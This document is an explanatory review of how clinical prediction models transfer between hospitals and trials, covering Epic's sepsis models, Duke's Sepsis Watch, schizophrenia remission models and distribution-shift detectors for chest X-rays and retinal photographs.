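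| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a patient's score is 3 until noon, when a doctor orders antibiotics. The score then rises to 7, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. The model has caught this case two hours early if every prediction before 2 p.m. counts, but has missed it if only predictions before noon count. The model's features include antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had acted before the patient met the criteria.

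Early predictions are also harder because the record holds less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they moved the cut-off to the first sign of suspicion, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of information therefore probably explains more than half of the drop in the Epic model's AUC, and reliance on clinicians' orders much of the rest. Whatever the cause, the drop counts against Epic's claim that the model finds patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss.

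All three AUCs come from the same patients at the same hospital, so comparing patient features could not have shown which one applied. A careful reader of Epic's documentation might have noticed the problem, but only by comparing the definitions of sepsis.

### Sicker patients at some hospitals

The model's performance also varied between hospitals, so the definition is only part of the explanation. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions, and more patients with cancer, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary by the University of Michigan's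 health policy institute (IHPI).

A hospital could have measured two of these three warning signs, the rates of other illnesses and of cancer among its patients, without any data on sepsis outcomes, so some of the variation was visible in population data. With only nine hospitals, though, it is hard to tell which of the three mattered, because hospitals that treat many cancer patients probably also have more sepsis and more patients with several conditions.

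The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Dutta and colleagues' figures for a newer version of the model fit this explanation. Its AUC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, all within one health system.

Case mix can produce differences of this size even if the model treats each kind of patient the same way everywhere. Suppose that every patient with sepsis is admitted to hospital. The model ranks them above other admitted patients 75% of the time and above patients who go home 97% of the time. If two-thirds of the patients without sepsis go home,

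AUC = 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.97 = 0.90.

Among admitted patients alone, the AUC is 0.75. The actual figures in Dutta and colleagues' study were similar. About 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for those admitted.

This pattern is a reason to compare populations only if the comparison shows whether the new patients are sicker or healthier. A distance score does not show this. Lyons and colleagues conclude that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

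### The newer model, trained on local patients

By 2026, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, had combined 22 studies of Epic's models in a meta-analysis covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's mean AUC was 0.65, close to the Michigan result, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The mean was 0.79 for Epic's model of patient deterioration, 0.76 for end-of-life care, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.62 for missed appointments. The mean AUCs for sepsis, end-of-life care and readmission were below the confidence intervals that Epic had reported.

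Epic responded that most of these studies tested first-generation models. Its second sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and each customer can train it on its own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested the second version at four health systems. It covered 227,091 encounters, and every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. The study compared the sites at whatever score threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases.

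| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

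The original model, which ran in the background on the same encounters, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site, and the gap in AUC between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. The second version also depended much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC fell by at most 0.03.

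All four sites defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The original model's AUC still varied by 0.19 between them, so real differences between the hospitals must have contributed to its uneven performance, in addition to any effect of the definition.

The sites still differed after local training. Michigan and Oregon, the two systems that consisted only of a large referral hospital, had more sepsis and lower AUCs, the same pattern as in the nine-hospital study. The thresholds varied even more. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

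The Michigan figure also leaves out many patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the other cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

Dutta and colleagues found that performance still depended on the definition of sepsis even after local training. Their study, also in JAMA Network Open, compared three definitions. They had trained the model using the Sepsis-3 definition on about 250,000 encounters from their own system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, but the AUC was highest for SEP-1, the definition behind a national measure of hospital quality.

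The ranking changes when the measure is the AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots *precision* against *recall*. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of sepsis cases that the model catches. The model's AUPRC was 0.24 for Sepsis-3, 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the CDC's surveillance definition. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients who have sepsis, so Sepsis-3 ranks first partly because more patients met it.

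The definitions also place onset at different times, with a median of 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 under the CDC definition. The AUCs follow the same order, at 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85, perhaps because an earlier onset leaves the model with less information.

Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alerts caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Clinicians would need to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

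### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke developed Sepsis Watch from 42,979 admissions to its main hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. The model is a neural network that processes a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medications as a sequence and updates its prediction every hour. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) report an AUC of 0.88 on held-out admissions. They expected other hospitals would probably need to retrain the model, or even develop new ones.

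In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, without retraining the model. They ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Two of the departments, Green and Wadsworth, are not attached to a hospital.

| Emergency department | Visits | With sepsis | AUC | AUPRC | Precision when recall is 60% |
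|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 24% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 23% |
| Green | 22,893 | 1.0% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 16% |
| Wadsworth | 12,737 | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 20% |

Green has the highest AUC, but its AUPRC is the lowest because sepsis is rare there. Its AUPRC is about 17 times what random guessing would achieve, compared with less than 7 times at Akron City. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, five of every six alerts at Green would still be false.

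The higher AUCs in Ohio are not directly comparable with the 0.88 at Duke because the populations differed. Duke's development data included only patients who were admitted, 19% of whom had sepsis. The Ohio data also included everyone who went home, and such patients are usually easy to rank below those with sepsis. When Duke tested the model on all of its emergency patients in 2018, the AUC was 0.94. The overall AUC in Ohio was 0.92, so the model may have performed slightly worse there. It may also have performed just as well, because the two studies counted predictions differently.

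Unlike the Epic model at Michigan, Sepsis Watch used the same definition of sepsis at its new hospital. At both Duke and Summa, a patient counted as having sepsis if the record showed at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage. The model was therefore still predicting the outcome Duke had trained it to predict, whatever else differed between the two hospitals.

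This evidence is less independent than the evidence from the Michigan study. Valan and colleagues include staff from Duke and from Cohere Med, the company that licensed the model. They also counted predictions up to the moment when a patient met the definition of sepsis, by which time a doctor might already have ordered treatment. Kamran and colleagues showed how much this can inflate the measured performance of a model that has access to clinicians' actions, and Sepsis Watch uses data on medications. Its AUC could be lower for predictions made before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

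The scores were far too high to read as risks. The model's output is meant to be the probability of sepsis within four hours. Valan and colleagues counted sepsis within 12 hours, yet it followed only 17% to 26% of alerts with scores of at least 0.9. The high rate of sepsis in the development data may be one reason, although the scores may have been too high at Duke as well. Summa could still use the scores to rank patients if it chose its own threshold. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.6 would catch 84% of cases an average of four hours early and produce 29 alerts a day.

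### Why the AUCs do not rank the two systems

The two tests differed in almost every respect, so Sepsis Watch's higher AUC (0.91 to 0.96 in Ohio, compared with 0.63 for the other model at Michigan) doesn't establish that it is a much better model.

| | Epic model at Michigan (2021 study) | Sepsis Watch in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Admitted to hospital | All emergency visits of at least an hour |
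| Definition of sepsis | CDC criteria, or a diagnosis code with inflammation and organ dysfunction | Inflammation, a blood culture order and organ damage |
| Period covered | Whole stay, until sepsis | First 36 hours, until sepsis |
| When an alert is correct | Sepsis later in the stay | Sepsis within 12 hours |

Measured performance also depends on the unit of analysis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations in two ways. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 when they treated every prediction as a separate case. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second.

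A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. Valan and colleagues say they could not do this because they had no access to Epic's model.

### What a similarity check would have advised

None of these studies ran a similarity check, so its advice is a matter of inference from the published descriptions of the patients.

An expert grader would probably have approved the original Epic model for use at Michigan. Epic had developed it on many patients at three US health systems, and Michigan is another large US health system that uses the same software. If the standard was Epic's reported AUC, the grader would have missed a failure. Michigan could not have calculated a numerical score, because Epic had not named the three systems or published their data. If Michigan had had access to the records, a significance test would almost certainly have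 given a warning, but only because samples of 405,000 and 38,455 make even trivial differences significant.

The second version would probably pass the check at all four health systems, since each had trained the model on its own recent patients. Approving it would be reasonable, but the check would not show that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37.

Almost any check would have given a reason not to move Sepsis Watch from Duke to Ohio. The Duke patients whose data were used to develop it had been admitted to a large academic hospital and stayed a median of four days, while the median visit in Ohio lasted between two and seven hours. About 29% of the Duke patients were Black, compared with 2% at Wadsworth. The Ohio data were also collected at least four years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

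The recorded illnesses differed even more. Hypertension appeared in the records of 47% of Duke's development patients and 4.8% of Akron City's. The population stability index for this feature is about 1.2, nearly five times the conventional threshold for a substantial shift. Far more than 4.8% of American adults have hypertension, so much of this gap probably reflects what staff had recorded in the previous year rather than the patients' health. The model still worked, judged by its AUC, so a warning based on the index would have been a false alarm.

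## Schizophrenia treatment models across five trials

Clinical trials avoid many of the differences between hospitals that complicated the sepsis studies, because a trial's protocol fixes who can take part, which drugs they receive, and how and when doctors measure the outcome. A model trained on one trial should therefore have a good chance of staying accurate in a similar one. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that predict which patients with schizophrenia will improve within four weeks of starting treatment. The models looked accurate on the patients they were trained on but did little better than chance in other trials.

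### The trials and the outcome

The drug company Janssen funded all five trials, which compared its antipsychotic paliperidone with placebo. They enrolled 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents between 2004 and 2009. The researchers analysed the 1,513 patients who had symptom scores at both the start and week four.

The researchers chose these five trials because they were comparable. Every patient had a current diagnosis of schizophrenia under the same diagnostic manual, and every trial collected similar information at the start. All five used the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms, such as delusions and social withdrawal, from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme), for a total between 30 and 210. The main outcome was remission, defined as a score of 3 (mild) or lower on each of eight core symptoms at week four.

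The table uses Chekroud and colleagues' trial names. The age and sex figures come from a later reanalysis, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025), which included slightly different sets of patients.

| Trial | Patients | Mean age | Male | Mean PANSS at start | In remission at week four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 182 | 15 | 60% | 90 | 32% |
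| Adults, "first episode" | 321 | 36 | 64% | 103 | 47% |
| Adults, chronic 1 | 430 | 37 | 67% | 92 | 30% |
| Adults, chronic 2 | 481 | 37 | 51% | 93 | 32% |
| Older adults | 99 | 70 | 28% | 91 | 24% |

### Accuracy inside and outside each trial

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which in this case is the average of a model's accuracy in patients who reached remission and its accuracy in those who did not. About 66% of patients did not reach remission, so a model that predicted "no remission" for everyone would be right that often, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

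Their main model was an *elastic net*, a regression that penalises large weights and can drop features. It started with 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood and urine tests, and terms that let a feature's effect differ between drug and placebo. They also tried a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees and can model complicated combinations of features. The results below are for the elastic net.

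| Patients used for testing | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

A model with a balanced accuracy of 54% has almost no practical use. Suppose that 34 of 100 patients will reach remission, and that the model correctly classifies 54% of them and 54% of the rest. It would predict remission for 18 of the 34 and for 30 of the other 66. Of those 48 patients, 38% would reach remission, compared with 34% of all patients.

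Balanced accuracy fell by 18 percentage points between the first test and the third, but 12 points of that drop occurred within the original trial, where the population had not changed. The true loss from changing trials may be smaller than the remaining 6 points, because the researchers tried 400 settings of the elastic net and reported the held-out accuracy of the best one, which tends to make that figure slightly too high.

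The pattern was similar with random forests and with three other definitions of improvement. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, or outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as how it recruited patients. A model cannot learn the effect of such a detail from a single trial, because the detail is the same for every patient in that trial.

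### Which moves a similarity check would have passed

A poor result counts as a failure that a similarity check missed only if the check would have approved moving the model. Five trials allow 20 moves from one trial to another, and 14 of them involve the teenagers or the older adults. Clinicians grading the populations, as the Tufts team did for cardiovascular models, would almost certainly have objected to those 14. A membership model could separate the teenagers from any of the adult groups by age alone.

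The two moves between the chronic trials are the clearest candidates for approval. Meltzer, Bobo and colleagues (2008) pooled these trials with a third in *Efficacy and Tolerability of Oral Paliperidone Extended-Release Tablets* and described all three as similarly designed. Each lasted six weeks, began with two weeks in hospital, admitted adults with a PANSS total between 70 and 120, and included a group taking olanzapine, another antipsychotic. The average age, symptom score and remission rate were nearly the same in the two chronic trials. Yet the best result for any of the 20 moves was only 61%, so models did not transfer well even between these two trials.

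Trials with similar designs can still differ in less obvious ways. In the pooled data, about a quarter of the patients taking 3 mg or 15 mg of paliperidone were Asian, but none of those taking 6 mg or 12 mg were. Random assignment within a trial would not produce this pattern, so the three trials cannot all have tested the same doses in the same places.

The "first episode" trial is harder to classify because its label appears to be wrong. *Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Paliperidone Extended-Release and Quetiapine in Inpatients* (Canuso et al., 2009), which has the same registration number, describes patients aged 18 to 65 who needed hospital care after their illness had recently worsened. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, they had chronic schizophrenia and had been ill for an average of ten years. A grader who trusted the label would have warned about a difference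 in stage of illness that did not exist.

The trial also differed from the chronic trials in other ways. Its patients had more severe symptoms, and some took quetiapine, another antipsychotic. After two weeks, doctors could add further psychiatric drugs, and more than half of the patients in every group received at least one. Remission at week four therefore partly reflected treatments that were not in the model's baseline data.

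All three moves that beat chance were between adult trials, excluding the trial in older adults. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 moves, the probability that all of them would be among the six between these trials is less than 2%. That is some evidence in favour of similarity. But these trials were also the largest, and larger trials produce better-trained models and make it easier to show that a result is above chance. Chekroud and colleagues add that the pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement.

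### Too many predictors

Three months after the study appeared, *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the poor results were instead due to the *peaking phenomenon*, in which adding predictors improves a model up to a point and then makes it worse. When Chekroud and colleagues pooled four trials, they had 1,032 to 1,414 patients for training, with 217 predictors in the elastic net and 137 in the random forest.

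Extra predictors do harm because some useless ones will appear useful by chance. In a sample of n patients, the correlation between a useless predictor and the outcome varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n. With 1,414 patients, about 5% of useless predictors will have a correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction, so about ten out of 200 would look at least as informative as a real predictor with that correlation. A model that gives weight to those ten is *overfitting*, and its predictions get worse on new patients, including those from the same trial.

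The problem is much worse for models trained on a single trial. The older adults' trial had 99 patients, 24 of whom reached remission, so the model had more than twice as many predictors as patients. At that sample size, the correlation that 5% of useless predictors exceed by chance is about four times as strong.

In the published version of this reanalysis, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation using 18 placebo-controlled trials of paliperidone or the closely related drug risperidone. These included the original five and had 4,634 patients with outcomes. They drew training and test patients at random from the whole pool, in the same numbers as in the original study, so the two groups did not differ systematically. They used 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. To match the original numbers of predictors, they added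 184 columns of random numbers for the elastic net and 104 for the random forest.

| Model | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 58% | 54% |
| Random forest | 61% | 53% |

With the random numbers included, the models did about as badly as Chekroud and colleagues' models, even though the training and test patients came from the same population. Overfitting alone could therefore produce the original result.

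This does not prove that it did, because the original study's additional predictors were real measurements, and some may have carried information. For the elastic net, all five of the original results also fell within the range expected with only 33 predictors, so those results fit either explanation. For the random forest, two of the five were worse than expected without the random numbers. Hieronymus and colleagues had also chosen the 33 predictors partly for their performance in earlier analyses, which may make the smaller models look better than they are. They acknowledge that differences between the trials may still have contributed.

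Their other results suggest that these differences were not decisive. They combined five types of model and trained the combination on 17 of 18 trials at a time, leaving out a different one each time. In 16 of the 18 left-out trials, its accuracy was within the range expected for randomly chosen patients. When they trained on randomly chosen patients instead, balanced accuracy was 60% with 384 patients and 63% with 4,384.

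The combined model did even better, at 68%, on 1,508 patients from three trials that had no placebo group. These patients differed enough from the training patients that a similarity check could reasonably have flagged them, which would have been a false alarm. About 29% came from trials in teenagers, compared with 6% of the training patients. All of them took an active drug, whereas 24% of the training patients took placebo. Only 13% had no outcome at week four, compared with 31% of the training patients.

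Hieronymus and colleagues say that a balanced accuracy of 63% to 68% is still far from clinically useful. Part of that accuracy may be trivial, because patients whose symptoms are already close to the remission cut-off are more likely to reach it. Simulations suggest why progress is slow. With 50 weak predictors (each with a correlation of 0.05), 450 useless ones and 1,600 training patients, an elastic net achieved 41% of the theoretically possible performance. Reducing the useless predictors to 150 raised this to 57%. Strong predictors were easy to find even in small datasets, so the researchers infer that the data trials usually collect probably contain none.

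### Success between two unlike populations

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, November 2025) reported models that did generalize. The team, which included two of Chekroud's co-authors, chose two trials because their patients differed. One had 594 patients with established schizophrenia, and the other had 323 European patients in a true first episode of psychosis.

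| | Established schizophrenia | First episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 41 | 26 |
| White | 65% | 96% |
| Mean PANSS at start | 76 | 89 |
| In remission at three months | 31% | 68% |
| Accuracy of a model trained on this group, in held-out patients | 69% | 62% |
| Accuracy of the same model in the other group | 64% | 66% |

These are balanced accuracies for predicting remission, and both models did better in the other population than Chekroud and colleagues' best model did in another trial. But the researchers who built these two models also tried to predict whether a patient's symptoms would fall by at least 25%, and those models failed in the other population. As with the competing definitions of sepsis, comparing features could not have shown which model to trust.

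The success was also only partial. The model from the established group overestimated the risk of not reaching remission in first-episode patients, as might be expected since more than twice as many of them recovered. When the researchers divided the established patients into four groups by initial severity, the model's accuracy was 50% to 62% within each group, compared with 69% overall. Much of its success therefore seems to come from differences in how ill patients were at the start.

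The number of patients per predictor cannot alone explain why one set of models transferred and the other did not. Coutts and colleagues used 91 predictors, which gives 3.5 patients per predictor in the first-episode trial and 6.5 in the other trial. Chekroud and colleagues had between 4.8 and 6.5 in their pooled analyses. The quality of the predictors may matter more. A test of mental speed was among the most important features in both of Coutts and colleagues' remission models, and unemployment was important in the first-episode model. Chekroud and colleagues did not include psychosocial information and suggest that it might have helped.

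### Why comparing populations cannot reveal overfitting

If Chekroud and colleagues are right that outcomes depend on the setting, the relation between features and outcome changed from trial to trial, and only outcomes from the new trial could have revealed the change. If Hieronymus and colleagues are right, the models never learned a stable relation. Similarity between the trial populations is not evidence against either problem.

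Overfitting also undermines the formula that splits a change in error into the effects of a new patient mix and new error rates. The formula requires the model's true error rates in the development population. If a developer estimates these rates from the training patients, the estimates will be too low, and the error will appear to rise at a new hospital even if neither the patients nor the disease has changed. In the five trials, the average balanced error was 28% on the training patients and 40% on held-out patients from the same trials. A similarity check would have found no systematic difference between those two groups, because the researchers had divided them at random.

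Unlike an outcome-relation shift, overfitting leaves evidence in the development data, so a hospital can check for it before it has outcomes of its own, for example by using the Tufts team's criteria for careful model development. The model built on 24 remissions and 217 predictors would have been a concern even before anyone compared its patients with those of another trial.

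## Shift detectors for medical images

An analyst can compare the ages, symptom scores and blood results in a clinical trial or hospital database one variable at a time, but images are harder to compare. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, an X-ray contains about 50,000 pixels, and most of them change if the patient stands slightly further to the left. Shift detectors for medical images therefore first summarise each image with a neural network.

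### How a detector compares two batches

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, typically a few dozen to about a thousand. The detector compares the lists from a reference batch, such as the images developers used to validate the model, with lists from another hospital or a later month, often using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

To test whether the MMD is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the images, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the MMD, usually hundreds of times. If 9 of 999 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 0.01. Most detectors raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so when nothing has changed, about one comparison in 20 will still raise an alarm.

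An *image-based detector* uses numbers that describe the image in general, such as an autoencoder's compressed representation of it. An *output-based detector* uses the clinical model's predictions. A model that looks for 14 abnormalities would provide 14 predicted probabilities for each image. An analyst can also build a membership model by training a neural network to tell the two batches apart. None of these methods requires diagnoses for the new images.

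Early results were encouraging. In *CHEXSTRAY*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined image summaries, model outputs and information stored with each X-ray, such as the patient's age, into a single shift score. When they simulated changes in a stream of X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the score tracked the model's AUC. But they assumed that the relation between image and diagnosis stayed fixed. They also found p-values too noisy to follow over time, so they used the size of the difference between distributions instead.

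### What determines a detector's sensitivity

Like any significance test, a detector misses small shifts in small batches. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, measured this with chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They drew two batches from the same population and replaced a growing share of one with images of men. With 4,000 images per batch, which a small hospital might need months to take, the detector gave an alarm when the share reached 40%, but with 500 per batch it gave none even at 50%.

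The detector was far more sensitive to some groups than to others. It raised an alarm when Kore and colleagues replaced 5% of a batch with patients aged 18 to 35, but only when they replaced 30% with patients over 65. Part of the reason may be that replacing 5% of the batch raises the share of young patients from 6% to about 11%, but the share of patients over 65 only from 62% to 64%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector picked up extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, although inpatients were three times as common.

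The detection rate also depends on the choice of network. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained membership models to detect a change in the quality of retinal photographs. With test batches of 500 photographs, a deep network detected the change every time and a shallow one only 18% of the time. With 100 photographs, the deep network's detection rate fell to 81%.

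A network's training also limits which shifts it can detect. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared networks on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. A network trained to recognise pneumonia was poor at detecting a change in the proportion of women, because it keeps the details that help with pneumonia and may discard the rest. Networks trained without labels keep more general information, and they detected such changes 85% of the time with 250 X-rays and every time with 1,000.

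Output-based detectors miss different kinds of shift. They detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, which is no better than their false-alarm rate. On mammograms, they detected 25% of scanner changes, compared with at least 80% for most image-based detectors. But they were much better at detecting changes in disease prevalence. Image-based detectors found fewer than half of those changes on average, even with 1,000 images. A hospital that uses only one type of detector could therefore receive no alarm after a large shift that the other type detects more reliably.

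### COVID-19 in Ontario's chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues used the pandemic as a natural experiment. Before March 2020, few X-rays showed the hazy patches in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19. Such images then became common, while fewer patients came to hospital with other illnesses. Radiologists could easily see both changes.

The researchers had 239,235 X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model for detecting 14 abnormalities. For each image, the detector combined 512 numbers from an autoencoder with the model's 14 outputs. It compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods, then moved both forward. When too few patients came for X-rays, the researchers lengthened the periods.

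The model's average AUC across the abnormalities stayed about the same throughout the first wave. The detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the wave. Because both of the periods it compared moved forward in time, it measured recent change rather than distance from the development population. A return to normal could therefore trigger it as easily as a departure from normal, and a slow change might never trigger it.

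Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor images as well as performance, because performance alone did not reveal an obvious change in the patients. They also point out that performance data can be late, expensive or wrong. Suppose a hospital checks a model's alerts every month in a fixed sample of 90 men and 10 women, and 8% of alerts are false in men and 20% in women, for an overall rate of 9.2%. If 90% of the hospital's patients were now women, the true rate would be 18.8%, but the rate in the fixed sample would still be 9.2%. An alarm about the change in patients would prompt the hospital to draw a new sample.

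The same experiment also supports the opposite conclusion, because average AUC did not fall when the alarm went off, so by that measure it was a false alarm. A hospital that had responded by switching off the model would have lost a tool that ranked patients as well as before. Kore and colleagues accept that a hospital does not need a shift detector for safety if diagnoses are perfect and performance is unchanged.

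The Ontario diagnoses were imperfect because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected the software's accuracy. An average over 14 abnormalities can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual abnormalities changed more. COVID-19 was not among the 14 abnormalities, so a stable AUC does not show whether the 14 were still the right ones to detect. The experiment shows that a detector can raise an alarm without a fall in average AUC, but it does not establish that the model was safe to use during the first wave.

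### Subgroup shifts in retinal photographs

Koch and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which a hospital's patients all resemble some of the development patients but come mainly from one subgroup. No single image is unusual, so only a comparison of whole batches can reveal the shift.

One study used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The model's sensitivity for disease serious enough to need referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from only 261 images. A hospital that mainly serves one group could therefore see quite different results from the overall validation.

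The table shows how many training images from each population the membership model needed to detect a shift to a single subgroup, using test batches of 500. Specificity is the share of patients without referable disease whom the clinical model correctly clears.

| New patients | Training images needed | Shifts detected | Clinical model's sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | – | – | 66% | 98% |
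| White patients only | 100 | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 100% | 66% | 97% |
| Latin American patients only | 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 66% | 98% |
| Women only | 30,000 | 79% | 66% | 98% |

The two shifts that were hardest to detect would have barely changed the model's performance, which is a point in favour of detectors. But the easily detected shifts had very different effects. The model missed more disease in white patients, caught more in patients with other eye diseases, and did about as well on the lower-quality images. A hospital could not tell from an alarm which of these effects to expect. Koch and colleagues say that a shift need not lead to poor performance and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and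 Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, likewise advise re-evaluating a model before deciding whether to retrain it.

### Alarms that have no effect on the model

More recently, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the gap between alarms and lost performance in two public chest X-ray models. In the last step, each model calculates its 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal numbers. If an output were the sum of just two of those numbers, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other would change both numbers but not the output.

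The researchers made six changes of this kind, which left all 18 outputs the same to at least 13 decimal places. An image-based detector that used the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while an output-based detector never did. The alarms correctly indicated that the internal numbers had changed, but they were false alarms about the model's behavior.

The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The image-based detector gave an alarm in 97% of cases and the output-based one in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the internal numbers could not affect the five outputs they analysed.

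They also tested whether the size of a shift could predict the rise in a model's Brier score. They fitted the relation on one model and some types of distortion, then applied it to the other model and a type of distortion left out of the fitting. Image-based measures predicted the damage no better than assuming that every distortion did average damage. Predictions based on the change in the model's average predicted probabilities had less than half the error of that guess. An image-based measure best predicted falls in AUC, however, while the change in average probabilities did worse than the guess. Which detector looks useful therefore depends on whether a hospital wants to predict changes in Brier score or in AUC.

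The distortions were artificial, and the two models had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on the undistorted images. The result for changes that don't affect a model's outputs is better supported, because it follows from the algebra and also appeared in two models with AUCs of about 0.77. Badea and colleagues recommend checking scanners and image processing after an image-based alarm, but waiting for evidence from the outputs or from diagnoses before withdrawing a model.

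### Identifying the kind of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues tried to make alarms more useful by identifying the kind of shift. Their method, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, first runs an image-based and an output-based detector together. If either gives an alarm, the software uses the model's predictions to estimate how common the disease is in the new batch, then redraws the reference batch to match. For example, if 20% of the reference images show pneumonia and the estimate for the new batch is 10%, it draws a reference batch with 10%.

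If the image-based difference disappears after this adjustment, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves must have changed, and the method compares the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, this indicates that prevalence changed as well. Otherwise, the method reports only a covariate shift, which could come from a different scanner or different patients.

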